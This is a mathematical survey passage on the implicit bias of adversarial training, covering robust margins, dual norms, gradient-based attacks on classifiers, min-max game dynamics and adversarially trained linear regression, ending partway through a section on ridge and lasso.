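# The implicit bias of adversarial training: which solutions it selects, and what is still unproved or untested

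## Adversarial training and the question of which solution it selects

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that small input changes designed to cause errors do not change its answers. Ordinary classifiers can be very sensitive to such changes. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested a neural network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, after changing the test images' pixel values by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. A network of the same kind trained on a mixture of clean and altered images misclassified 17.9% of altered test images.

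Standard training minimises the loss, a measure of error, on the unmodified training data. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst perturbation of each training example within a set radius. In both cases, a large model usually has many weight settings that achieve equally low loss, and which one training reaches depends on the algorithm. Implicit bias is an algorithm's tendency to reach one kind of minimiser rather than another when their loss is the same. This bias matters because two models with the same training loss can behave quite differently on new inputs.

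### The objective and the training loop

Most later work uses the formulation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which puts a maximum inside a minimum. For n training examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, a model with weights w, and a loss ℓ, the problem is

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le \varepsilon}\ \ell(w;\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i).$$

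Here δᵢ is the perturbation of example i, and the radius ε is its maximum size, measured in a chosen norm. An ℓ∞ limit lets every coordinate (every pixel, say) change by up to ε, while an ℓ2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation at ε. The inner maximisation is the search for the worst δᵢ at the current weights, and the robust loss is the resulting loss, which training minimises over the weights. Setting ε to zero gives standard training.

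The training loop alternates between the two problems, as Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) describe for a linear classifier in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*. The algorithm first holds the weights fixed and finds the worst perturbation of each example. It then holds the perturbations fixed and takes one gradient descent step on the weights, using the loss on the perturbed examples. Changing the weights changes the worst perturbations, so the algorithm recomputes them at the start of the next round.

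For a linear classifier the attack has an exact formula. For a deep network the inner maximisation is a hard problem with many local maxima, and practitioners settle for an approximation. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(w;x,y)\big).$$

It moves every coordinate by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss, as though the loss were a linear function of the input. In logistic regression this happens to give the true worst case. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each one:

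$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(w;x^{t},y)\big)\Big),$$

where Π moves any point that has strayed outside the allowed region back into it.

Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD approximates the maximum loss by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images from MNIST and from CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. The losses it reached clustered tightly, without outliers, which is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. This does not show that PGD finds the true maximum, and they allow that isolated higher peaks may exist. Training in practice therefore minimizes an estimate of the robust loss that can err only by being too low, and nobody measures the size of that error during training.

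### Why so many weight settings tie

A model with more weights than training examples is overparameterised, and it can usually fit its data in infinitely many ways. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives a small case with one training example, x = (1, 2) with target 1, and a linear model with two weights. Every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fits the example exactly. Gradient descent from zero stops at (0.2, 0.4), the point on that line closest to the origin. Coordinate descent, which at each step changes only the weight with the steepest slope, stops at (0, 0.5). Both solutions have zero squared loss, but their predictions for a new input (1, 0) are 0.2 and 0 respectively.

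In classification, the usual losses are the exponential loss, exp(−y w·x), and the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), with labels y of +1 or −1. Data are separable if some w classifies every example correctly, giving each a score y w·x above zero. Doubling such a w doubles every score and shrinks every term of the loss, but no finite w brings the loss to zero. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, on separable data, gradient descent with a small enough step sends the length of w to infinity and the loss to zero.

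Classification depends only on the sign of w·x, and therefore on the direction of w rather than its length. Typically, many directions separate the data. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) gives an example with two points, x₁ = (0.5, 0.25) and x₂ = (0.5, 0.5), both labelled +1. The directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1) all classify both points correctly, and the loss tends to zero as w grows along any of them. Which minimiser an algorithm reaches therefore depends on which direction w converges to.

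### What standard training selects

Results on which solution standard training selects use the margin, which is the smallest score y w·x over the training examples, divided by a norm of w. With the ℓ2 norm, the margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example.

Soudry and colleagues show that on any separable data set, gradient descent on the exponential or logistic loss converges to the direction with the largest ℓ2 margin, wherever it starts. This is the solution of the hard-margin support vector machine, an older method that maximizes the margin explicitly, though the loss here includes no such objective. In the two-point example the limit is (2, 1), whose boundary is about 0.56 from the nearer point, against 0.5 for (1, 0) and 0.25 for (0, 1). Gradient descent favors the largest margin because the loss has an exponential tail. As w grows, distant examples contribute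 a vanishing share of the gradient, so the closest ones determine the direction. Losses with other tails can behave differently. *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis* covers a broader class, including losses with polynomial tails, for which gradient descent still converges to one direction, but a smoothed version of the margin determines which.

Convergence to the limiting direction is very slow. For almost every data set, the loss shrinks like 1/t after t steps, but the distance to the limiting direction shrinks only like 1/log t. Halving this distance requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. A theorem about the limit is therefore weak evidence about a run stopped after a few hundred passes over the data.

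Gunasekar and colleagues extend the result to steepest descent, the family of methods that take the best step of bounded size in a chosen norm. Gradient descent uses the ℓ2 norm, coordinate descent uses ℓ1, and sign descent (which uses only the signs of the gradient's entries) uses ℓ∞. For the exponential loss and bounded step sizes, each method maximises the margin of its own norm. On the two points above, with the same loss as for gradient descent, coordinate descent tends to (1, 0) and sign descent to (1, 1) because they measure step size in different norms.

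The result does not extend to every loss or optimizer. With the squared loss, the end point of steepest descent depends on the step size, and even infinitely small steps need not lead to the solution of smallest norm. The end point of AdaGrad, which rescales each weight's step by its past gradients, still depends on the starting point and step size even with the exponential loss.

For neural networks the main theorem comes from Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. A network f is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by k > 0 multiplies its output by a fixed power of k:

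$$f(kw;x) = k^{L} f(w;x).$$

Fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero, qualify once one removes their bias terms, and L is then the number of layers. The theorem needs a loss with an exponential tail and a moment in training at which the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every example correctly. From then on, under gradient flow (gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps), every limiting direction of the weights is that of a KKT point of the problem

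$$\min_{w}\ \tfrac12\|w\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(w;x_i)\ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i.$$

An exact solution to this problem would maximise the margin. A KKT point only meets the problem's first-order conditions, meaning that, to first order, no small permitted change makes the weights shorter. This guarantees the best solution for a linear model but not for a deep network, and Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct cases where gradient descent ends with a smaller margin than the best available. Their theorem for gradient descent with finite step sizes also requires a smooth network, which rules out ReLU. *Flavors of Margin (2024)* extends margin maximisation in homogeneous networks from gradient descent to every steepest descent method.

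This margin is related to robustness because dividing it by a constant that limits how fast the output can change with the input gives a lower bound on the ℓ2 distance from a training example to the decision boundary. Lyu and Li found that ℓ2 robustness improved noticeably on both training and test data when they continued standard training for longer.

### Dual norms and the robust margin

How far can an attack of radius ε push a linear score w·x? Take w = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1. Under an ℓ∞ limit the attacker can change both coordinates by 0.1, so the perturbation (−0.1, 0.1) lowers the score by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. That is ε times the ℓ1 norm of w, 3 + 4 = 7. Under an ℓ2 limit the largest drop is 0.5, ε times the Euclidean length 5. Under an ℓ1 limit the attacker does best to spend everything on the larger weight, for a drop of 0.4. The norm of the weights that measures this damage is the dual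 of the norm that limits the perturbation:

$$\|w\|_{*} = \max_{\|\delta\|\le 1}\ w\cdot\delta .$$

The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

For linear classifiers, the inner maximisation therefore disappears from the formula. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the robust logistic loss of one example is log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)). This resembles ℓ1 regularisation, which adds a penalty on ‖w‖₁ to the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the penalty here is inside the loss, so its effect can fade once the model classifies an example correctly by a large margin, unlike that of a penalty added outside the loss.

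The margin changes in the same way. The robust margin is the smallest score over all allowed perturbations of all training points, divided by a norm of the weights. For ℓ∞ attacks and the ℓ2 norm it is

$$\frac{\min_i\, y_i\, w\cdot x_i \;-\; \varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}.$$

Data are robustly separable if some w makes this positive. The ℓ1 norm in the formula comes from the attack, and the ℓ2 norm comes from the geometry of gradient descent. Inconsistent names for margins can obscure this difference. Gunasekar and colleagues name a margin after the norm of the weights, while Li and colleagues name it after the norm of the perturbation, so the same margin is an "ℓ1 margin" in one paper and an "ℓ∞-norm margin" in the other.

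### Selection by the objective and selection by the algorithm

Adversarial training can favour a solution because of its objective rather than an implicit bias. For linear classifiers with the exponential loss, Li and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on whether the perturbation radius ε is below or above the largest radius at which the data stay robustly separable. Below that threshold, the robust loss has no finite minimiser and approaches zero along many directions, so the algorithm determines which one training follows. Above it, the robust loss has exactly one minimiser, which is also the solution of standard training with an explicit penalty on the dual norm of the weights. Any algorithm that converges to the minimum must return this solution, so changing the optimiser can alter the speed of training but not its result.

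In the two-point example, the threshold for ℓ∞ attacks is 0.5. At ε = 0.25, the direction (0, 1) no longer brings the robust loss to zero, since an attack can push x₁ onto its boundary, but (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1) still do. Gradient descent on the robust loss tends to (1, 0), the direction of largest robust margin, whereas standard training tends to (2, 1). At any ε above 0.5, the only minimiser of the robust loss is w = 0, which gives every input the same score.

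An experiment that compares adversarially trained models has to separate implicit bias from the effect of the training objective. If two optimisers reach different solutions with equally low robust loss, the difference is evidence of implicit bias. But when adversarial training gives sparser weights than standard training, the dual-norm term in the objective may fully explain the sparsity.

Almost no theoretical or numerical results on the implicit bias of adversarial training existed in 2019, when Li and colleagues wrote that existing work on adversarial training "neglect[s] the algorithmic effect". Since then, theorems have appeared for linear models and some idealised networks, along with a few controlled experiments. There is still no theory for the procedure people use in practice, which combines random batches, large steps, and adversarial examples generated by FGSM or PGD. Feng and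 Paudice observe that most of the theory assumes deterministic gradient descent with infinitely small steps, or with steps exponentially small in the dimension of the data. Their theorem allows a constant step of any size, but it covers only linear logistic regression with full-batch gradients and an exact inner maximisation.

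## Why the theory for ordinary training does not carry over

The margin theorems for standard training rest on a short argument. Take a linear classifier with the exponential loss 𝓛(w) = Σᵢ exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ) and gradient flow, under which w moves with velocity −∇𝓛(w). Let u be the direction of length 1 with the largest ℓ2 margin, and let γ > 0 be that margin. Every example then satisfies yᵢ u·xᵢ ≥ γ, and therefore

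$$-u\cdot\nabla \mathcal{L}(w)=\sum_i e^{-y_i w\cdot x_i}\; y_i\, u\cdot x_i\ \ge\ \gamma\, \mathcal{L}(w).$$

Because u has length 1, the gradient is at least γ𝓛(w) long. Gradient flow lowers 𝓛 at the rate ‖∇𝓛‖², so −log 𝓛 rises at the rate ‖∇𝓛‖²/𝓛, which is at least γ‖∇𝓛‖, or γ times the speed of w. The smallest score never lies below −log 𝓛. Adding up over time gives

$$\min_i\, y_i\, w(t)\cdot x_i\ \ge\ \gamma\,\|w(t)\|_2 - C,$$

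where C depends only on the starting point. The length of w grows without limit, so after division by that length the margin tends to γ, the largest value possible.

Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, follow the same plan to prove that, in the adversarial training of linear classifiers, steepest descent with infinitely small steps maximises the robust margin in its own norm. They bound the margin from below at every moment, using an inequality between the gradient and the best robust margin. Earlier versions of that inequality covered either gradient descent or the unperturbed loss, so they had to prove a new one for other steepest descent methods on the perturbed loss. More steps of the argument fail for nonlinear models and inexact attacks.

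### The training points move with the weights

The xᵢ in the inequality above are constants, but each step of adversarial training uses xᵢ + δᵢ, where δᵢ depends on the current w. The proof also requires one fixed function whose value falls at the rate ‖∇𝓛‖², and it is not obvious that steps on changing data lower any single function.

When the inner maximisation is exact, a classical result called Danskin's theorem settles the matter. Mądry and colleagues state it for a function g(w, δ), here the loss of one example, that is differentiable in w with a gradient continuous in w and δ together. The perturbation δ ranges over a compact set S, such as all perturbations of size at most ε. Write R(w) for the maximum of g(w, δ) over S, and S*(w) for the set of perturbations that attain it. Then R has a slope in every direction h, namely

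$$R'(w;h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(w)}\ h\cdot\nabla_w\, g(w,\delta).$$

If only one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, R is differentiable at w and ∇R(w) = ∇_w g(w, δ*). The dependence of δ* on w contributes nothing to first order, so an algorithm that finds δ*, holds it fixed and takes a gradient step is doing ordinary gradient descent on the robust loss.

When several perturbations tie for the highest loss, a gradient step computed at one of them can increase the robust loss R. Mądry and colleagues state as a corollary that the negative gradient at any maximiser, if nonzero, is a descent direction for R. Their proof shows that R rises along the positive gradient, which implies the corollary when the maximiser is unique but not when there are ties. Consider a model with a single weight w, one example x = 0.1 labelled +1, ε = 0.25 and the exponential loss. At w = 0 every perturbation gives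 a loss of 1. If the attack returns δ = −0.25, the perturbed point is −0.15 and the gradient step moves w to −s for some s > 0. The robust loss there is exp(0.35s), which is greater than 1. For a linear model the step still follows a subgradient of a convex function, and subgradient methods can converge despite such steps, but a proof cannot assume that the loss falls at every step.

When the attack is approximate, successive training steps need not lower any single fixed function. PGD may stop at a local maximum, which Mądry and colleagues suggest treating as the exact maximum over some smaller set of perturbations. The training step then lowers the worst loss over that smaller set. But the set depends on where PGD stopped, so it may change after the next update.

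The chain rule shows what goes missing. Write δ(w) for the perturbation that the attack returns, and suppose that it varies smoothly with w. The loss measured on the perturbed example has the gradient

$$\nabla_w\big[\ell(w;x+\delta(w),y)\big]=\nabla_w\ell\,\big|_{\delta\ \text{fixed}}+\Big(\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial w}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_x\ell .$$

The training loop uses only the gradient term with δ fixed and leaves out the term that comes from δ changing with the weights. At an exact maximum the omitted term is zero, because no allowed change of δ can raise the loss to first order. For an approximate attack it is generally not zero, and the training step may not be the gradient of any function. An FGSM perturbation jumps whenever an entry of the input gradient changes sign, and in a nonlinear model the measured loss can jump with it.

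Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training on MNIST and CIFAR10. This is good evidence that approximate gradients are accurate enough to optimise with. The margin argument requires more, because it depends on how fast the loss falls relative to the distance w travels, over an unlimited time.

### The robust loss has kinks

Even when the worst-case attack on a linear classifier is computed exactly, the loss still contains a norm of the weights. Under ℓ2 attacks of size up to ε, the robust exponential loss of one example is exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₂). In directions perpendicular to w, the curvature of ‖w‖₂ is 1/‖w‖₂, which grows without bound as w approaches zero. With ε = 0.1, the norm term adds about 100 to the curvature of the loss when w has length 0.001, and about 100,000 when w has length 0.000001.

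Gradient flow is indifferent to this, but a proof for finite steps usually relies on the bound

$$\mathcal{L}(w-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L})\ \le\ \mathcal{L}(w)-\eta\Big(1-\frac{\eta\beta}{2}\Big)\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|_2^2,$$

where η is the step size and β is an upper limit on the curvature. The bound guarantees progress only for η below 2/β, and near the origin the robust loss has no finite β. The origin is also a common starting point. For ℓ2 attacks the difficulty is mostly one of getting started, since a run whose loss has dropped below its value at w = 0, and stays there, keeps some distance from the origin.

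Under ℓ∞ attacks the term is ε‖w‖₁, which has a kink wherever any single weight is zero, and training can reach these kinks at any time. Suppose a positive example has the value 0.1 in some coordinate, and ε = 0.25. While the weight on that coordinate is positive, the attack shifts the value to −0.15, so the gradient step lowers the weight. Once the weight is negative, the attack shifts the value to 0.35, so the step raises the weight. With a fixed step size, the weight can jump back and forth across zero, and the jumps shrink only as the loss does. Tsilivis and colleagues avoid the problem by analysing infinitely small steps, and they state that the kinks do not affect the limit. Proofs for finite steps have to control the step size near the kinks.

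### Rescaling the weights must not change the attack

For a homogeneous network, dividing the score by ‖w‖ᴸ gives a margin that depends only on the direction of w. Lyu and Li's theorem relies on this property to define the margin of a limiting direction. Under attack, the relevant score is y f(w; x + δ(w)). Multiplying the weights by k changes this score to kᴸ y f(w; x + δ(kw)), which is kᴸ times the old score only if the perturbation δ(kw) lowers the original network's score as much as δ(w) does.

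An exact attack always passes this test, because rescaling multiplies the scores of all perturbed inputs by the same positive number, so the same input still has the lowest score. FGSM also passes, because it uses only the signs of the gradient, which rescaling does not change.

An attack whose step depends on the size of the gradient can fail as the weights grow. Consider the score wx at x = 1 with label +1, the logistic loss and ε = 0.3. Suppose the attack takes one step of size 1 along the raw gradient. It moves the input by 0.27 at w = 1 but by less than 0.0005 at w = 10, although both weights define the same classifier. As training increases the size of the weights, the attack moves the inputs less and less, so late in the run the model is in effect undergoing standard training.

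Tsilivis and colleagues restate a theorem of Lyu and Zhu on adversarially trained homogeneous networks that simply assumes the worst perturbation to be scale-invariant.

### The robust margin of a nonlinear model has no formula

The dual-norm formula for linear classifiers shows which kind of solution the robust margin favours, for example one with a small ℓ1 norm. No such formula exists even for a kernel model, which applies a linear classifier to fixed nonlinear features φ(x) of the input.

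Suppose the input is a single number x, the features are (x, x²), and the adversary can move x by up to ε = 0.5. With weights (0, 1), the score is x². For a positive example at x = 1, the worst perturbation moves the input to 0.5, and the score drops by 0.75. For a positive example at x = 3, the drop is 2.75. With weights (0, −1), the drop at x = 1 is 1.25. The drop therefore cannot be a norm of the weights, because a norm has the same value for every training point and for w and −w.

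The inequality at the start of this section still holds in a kernel model if the inner maximisation is exact. The score of each perturbed example is still linear in w, so gradient flow on the exponential loss still tends to the largest robust margin if some w makes that margin positive. However, we no longer know what the limit looks like. Tsilivis and colleagues write that it is unclear how to compute the right margin without further assumptions on φ, so one cannot easily argue that a particular optimiser has the better bias. In a deep network the score is not linear in w, so the inequality fails as it does in standard training, where the theory guarantees only a KKT point.

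### Alternating play may not converge

One can also view adversarial training as a zero-sum game, in which an attacker chooses perturbations, a defender chooses weights, and whatever one gains the other loses. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own. The proofs for standard training involve no attacker and need only that the loss keeps falling. In a game, a step that lowers the loss against the current attack may raise it against the next one.

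*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) presents a case in which this prevents convergence. The defender picks a linear classifier w to minimise the expected hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y w·x), plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖₂². The attacker may change each feature by up to ε. Given the label y, the features are independent, and feature i has mean yμᵢ. Feature i is non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, because the attacker can then move its mean to zero or past it.

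The attacker and defender take turns, and each responds optimally to the other's last move. Suppose a non-robust feature has mean 0.01 for the positive class, ε is 0.02 and the feature's current weight is positive. The attacker shifts the mean to −0.01. The defender trains to completion on the shifted data, where a positive value now indicates the negative class, and gives the feature a negative weight or none. If the weight is negative, the attacker shifts the mean to 0.03 and the defender returns to a positive weight. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight of a non-robust feature never keeps its sign from one round to the next, so the squared distance between successive weight vectors is at least the total squared weight on the non-robust features.

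Non-convergence requires that this total not shrink to zero. They show that it stays above a positive constant for data with many weak non-robust features and one robust feature that agrees with the label with some fixed probability. The result requires bounded variances, enough non-robust features, a large enough λ, and an ε more than twice the mean of each non-robust feature. When ε is that large, the attack moves each non-robust feature's mean to the other side of zero and farther from it than before, so the feature predicts the label better than it did, but with the sign reversed.

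The game nevertheless has a Nash equilibrium, and all its equilibria share the same classifier, which puts zero weight on every non-robust feature. In one equilibrium, the attacker shifts the robust features by the full ε and each non-robust feature by exactly its mean, so that the non-robust features no longer predict the label. Because the classifier ignores those features, every perturbation of them does equal damage, and the attacker can do no better with a different one. Whether an equilibrium exists depends on the rules of the game. Balcan and colleagues note that earlier work by Pinot and colleagues found none between deterministic players when the attacker refrains from perturbations that do not change the prediction.

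Substituting the formula for the worst perturbation into the loss turns the game into an ordinary minimisation, whose solution also ignores the non-robust features. On synthetic data with 2,000 non-robust features, alternating training reached 100% accuracy on clean inputs and 0% under attack. Minimising the substituted loss gave 70% on both, which is how often the one robust feature predicts the label correctly. On MNIST zeros and ones, with a linear classifier and ε = 64/255, minimising the substituted loss gave about 80% robust accuracy after ten rounds, and alternating training gave about 20%.

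This failure comes from training too long against an outdated attack, so it applies less to the usual training loop, which recomputes the attack before each gradient step. In the MNIST experiment the defender took five gradient steps per round. When Balcan and colleagues cut this to one, the two methods reached similar robust accuracy, and the accuracy of alternating training dropped by 10% with one extra step and by almost 20% with two. They call the agreement at one step surprising, but Danskin's theorem predicts it, because alternating training is gradient descent on the substituted loss if the algorithm recomputes an exact attack before every step. The penalty also gives the robust loss a single minimiser, so the failure is a failure to reach that solution rather than a case of implicit bias.

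### Selection in other min-max problems

Some min-max problems have many solutions, and a few results outside adversarial training concern which one an algorithm finds. The basic method is gradient descent-ascent, which moves the minimising variable x down its gradient and the maximising variable y up its own at the same time. It diverges even on f(x, y) = xy, whose only solution is (0, 0). With a step size of 0.1 for both variables, the distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per step and is about 145 times its initial value after 1,000 steps.

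Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, show that the method fails on every bilinear problem, f(x, y) = xᵀBy, if its step sizes are non-negative, equal for both players or constant over time. It converges on a schedule that breaks all of these conventions. In one step x moves forward by h times its gradient while y moves backward by the same factor, and in the next step they swap roles. Two steps together give

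$$x\ \to\ (I-h^2BB^{\top})\,x,\qquad y\ \to\ (I-h^2B^{\top}B)\,y .$$

For small h, this shrinks every component of x and y that affects the payoff and leaves the others unchanged, so the method ends at the solution nearest its starting point.

The function f(x₁, x₂, y) = x₁·y is an example. Its solutions are all points with x₁ = 0 and y = 0, whatever the value of x₂. Starting from x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, y = 1 with h = 0.5, the first step gives x₁ = y = 0.5 and the second gives x₁ = y = 0.75. Each further pair of steps multiplies both by 0.75, so they tend to zero. The slope of f in x₂ is zero everywhere, so x₂ stays at 3, and the limit (0, 3, 0) is the closest solution to the start. Gradient descent on an underdetermined least-squares problem selects its solution in the same way, by never moving in directions that do not affect the loss. In the example, the maximising player does not influence which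 solution is selected.

In experiments by Leal (2026), reported in the single-author preprint *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, the equilibrium selected did depend on the algorithm. Leal ran standard solvers on small zero-sum games whose equilibria are all known exactly. In one game, a player has three actions, and the equilibrium strategies assign them probabilities (p, 2p, 1 − 3p) for any p from 0 to 1/3. R-NaD, a solver that keeps its strategy close to a reference strategy and periodically updates the reference, reached p = 0.218, the most random of the equilibria. CFR⁺, which averages its strategies over time, reached p = 0.275. Across 162 randomly generated games on which both solvers converged, R-NaD reached the most random equilibrium every time, while CFR⁺ reached a less random one in 94% of them.

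The two agreed on games with symmetric sets of equilibria. R-NaD's choice also changed when Leal changed the initial reference, so the preference for randomness came from starting at the uniform strategy. Leal offers the general rule as a conjecture. The players in these games choose probabilities over a handful of actions, which is far from training a network, but the experiments show that different solvers can reach different, equally good solutions to the same min-max problem.

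For functions that are not bilinear, gradient descent-ascent can converge to a point that is not a solution. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) prove in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization* that the method's stable points can include points that are not local min-max points. An example is the origin for f(x, y) = x² + 2xy + y²/2. When x = 0, the payoff is y²/2, so y = 0 is the maximising player's worst choice. Yet the method converges there when both players take small steps of equal size. If the maximising player's steps are more than twice as large as the other player's, the method moves away from the origin.

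This reversal is general. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, prove that a sufficiently regular critical point is stable for all large enough ratios of the maximiser's step size to the minimiser's if and only if it is a strict local solution of the problem in which the maximiser moves second. At a very large ratio, the maximiser nearly finishes between updates of the minimiser, which is close to an exact inner maximisation. The theorem covers smooth functions and behaviour near a single point, and does not determine which of several valid solutions a run will reach.

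### What an exact inner maximisation removes

If an algorithm solves the inner maximisation exactly before every gradient step, every step follows a (sub)gradient of the same robust loss, so the moving data are no longer an obstacle. The scaling condition holds automatically for homogeneous networks. Exact maximisation also removes the sign-flipping in the game of Balcan and colleagues, provided the steps are small enough to handle the kinks in that loss.

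A better attack would not remove the kinks or the unbounded curvature, because they are properties of the robust loss itself. Nor would it provide a formula for the robust margin of a nonlinear model. For deep networks, a proof must either assume an exact attack or replace Danskin's theorem with a result that holds when the attack is inexact. For linear classifiers, a proof has to deal only with the kinks.

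## Theorems for linear regression and for very high dimension

In linear regression, the robust loss has a closed form and reaches its minimum at finite weights, unlike the classification losses on robustly separable data. With the squared loss, that minimiser is usually unique when ε > 0, so much of what might look like an algorithm's bias in adversarial regression comes from the objective.

### The robust squared loss

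Let r = y − w·x be the residual, the error of the prediction on one example. A perturbation δ turns it into r − w·δ, and w·δ can take any value from −ε‖w‖∗ to ε‖w‖∗, where ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm. The attacker does best to push the residual further from zero, which brings its size to |r| + ε‖w‖∗. The robust loss over n examples is therefore

$$R(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|y_i-w\cdot x_i|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2 .$$

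An interpolator is a model that fits every training label exactly. All interpolators have zero standard loss, but their robust loss is ε²‖w‖∗², so a smaller dual norm gives a smaller robust loss for any ε > 0. It is less obvious that the overall minimiser of the robust loss should be an interpolator, because shrinking the weights can reduce the attack term while worsening the fit.

Take a single data point, x = (2, 1) with target y = 1. At ε = 0, every point on the line 2w₁ + w₂ = 1 is a minimiser. Under ℓ∞ attacks, minimising R amounts to minimising |1 − s| + ε‖w‖₁, where s = 2w₁ + w₂ is the prediction. Since |s| is at most 2‖w‖₁, with equality only when w₂ = 0,

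$$|1-s|+\varepsilon\|w\|_1\ \ge\ |1-s|+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}|s| .$$

For any ε between 0 and 2, the right-hand side is smallest only at s = 1, because moving s up towards 1 reduces the error by more than it increases the norm term. Only w = (0.5, 0) attains this minimum, so it is the unique solution. Under ℓ2 attacks, |s| is at most √5‖w‖₂, with equality only when w is a multiple of (2, 1), and the same reasoning gives (0.4, 0.2) for every ε between 0 and √5 ≈ 2.24. When ε is above the corresponding limit, the minimiser is w = 0.

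In standard training, gradient descent from zero stops at (0.4, 0.2) and coordinate descent stops at (0.5, 0), as in the example of Gunasekar and colleagues with the coordinates swapped. Under adversarial training, the attack's norm, rather than the optimiser, determines which of the two points is the solution.

### The threshold radius

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove the general version. They assume that the data matrix X, whose rows are the examples, has full row rank, which guarantees that an interpolator exists. The interpolator of smallest dual norm then minimises the robust loss if and only if ε is at most

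$$\bar\varepsilon=\frac{1}{n\,\|\hat\alpha\|_\infty},\qquad \hat\alpha=\arg\max_{\alpha}\ \alpha\cdot y\ \ \text{subject to}\ \ \|X^{\top}\alpha\|\le 1 .$$

The constraint uses the same norm as the attack. For ℓ∞ attacks, the problem is a linear program. For ℓ2 attacks, it only requires solving a linear system, since α̂ is (XXᵀ)⁻¹y divided by the length of the minimum-norm interpolator. For the single point above, the ℓ∞ constraint is 2|α| ≤ 1, so α̂ = 0.5 and the threshold is 2, as before.

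Each entry α̂ᵢ is a price. It measures how fast the smallest achievable norm falls if the model may miss the target of example i by a little. Let N be the smallest dual norm of any interpolator. By the definition of α̂, weights with residuals rᵢ have a dual norm of at least N − Σα̂ᵢrᵢ. A mean of squares is never below the square of the mean, so

$$\sqrt{R(w)}\ \ge\ \frac1n\sum_i|r_i|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\ \ge\ \varepsilon N+\sum_i|r_i|\Big(\frac1n-\varepsilon|\hat\alpha_i|\Big).$$

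Below the threshold every bracket is positive, so any w that misses a target has an objective value above εN, the minimum-norm interpolator's value. The theorem does not claim uniqueness, but this argument shows that strictly below the threshold the minimisers are exactly the interpolators of smallest dual norm.

The robust loss has only one minimizer for ℓ2 attacks but can have several for ℓ∞ attacks. With x = (1, 1), y = 1 and ε below 1, all points on the line segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same ℓ1 norm and the same robust loss. Gradient flow from zero updates the two weights equally and ends at (0.5, 0.5), whereas coordinate descent ends at a corner such as (1, 0). This is implicit bias in the strict sense, but it occurs only when the data happen to produce such a tie.

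Ribeiro and colleagues describe the change at the threshold as abrupt. Ridge regression, which adds λ‖w‖₂² to the mean squared error, and lasso, which adds λ‖w‖₁, approach an interpolator only as λ tends to zero, whereas adversarial training fits the data exactly at every positive radius up to the threshold. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 Gaussian features, the training error dropped to zero at the threshold predicted by the formula.

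With a single example, the weights themselves jump from zero to a perfect fit, because the threshold equals the radius at which zero becomes the minimiser. That radius is ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, again in the attacker's norm. With more examples, there is usually a range between the two. Take x₁ = (1, 0, 0) and x₂ = (0, 2, 0), both with target 1, under ℓ∞ attacks. Here α̂ = (1, 0.5), so the threshold is 0.5, while zero becomes the minimiser at 1. The minimiser is (1, 0.5, 0) up to ε = 0.5, about (0.84, 0.5, 0) at 0.55 and about (0, 0.24, 0) at 0.75. As ε grows past the threshold, the fit to x₁ worsens first, because x₁ needs the larger weight, and the change is continuous.

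The same example contradicts an earlier bound. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, state that some minimiser interpolates when the radius is below the smallest nonzero entry of X. That entry is 1 here, but no minimiser interpolates at radii just above 0.5. The weaker claim that some positive threshold exists still holds, by the 2023 theorem.

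### Ridge regression, lasso and robustness at test time

Above the threshold, adversarial training behaves much like a penalty on the weights. Expanding the square gives

$$R(w)=\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2+2\varepsilon\|w\|_*\cdot\frac1n\sum_i|r_i|+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2 .$$

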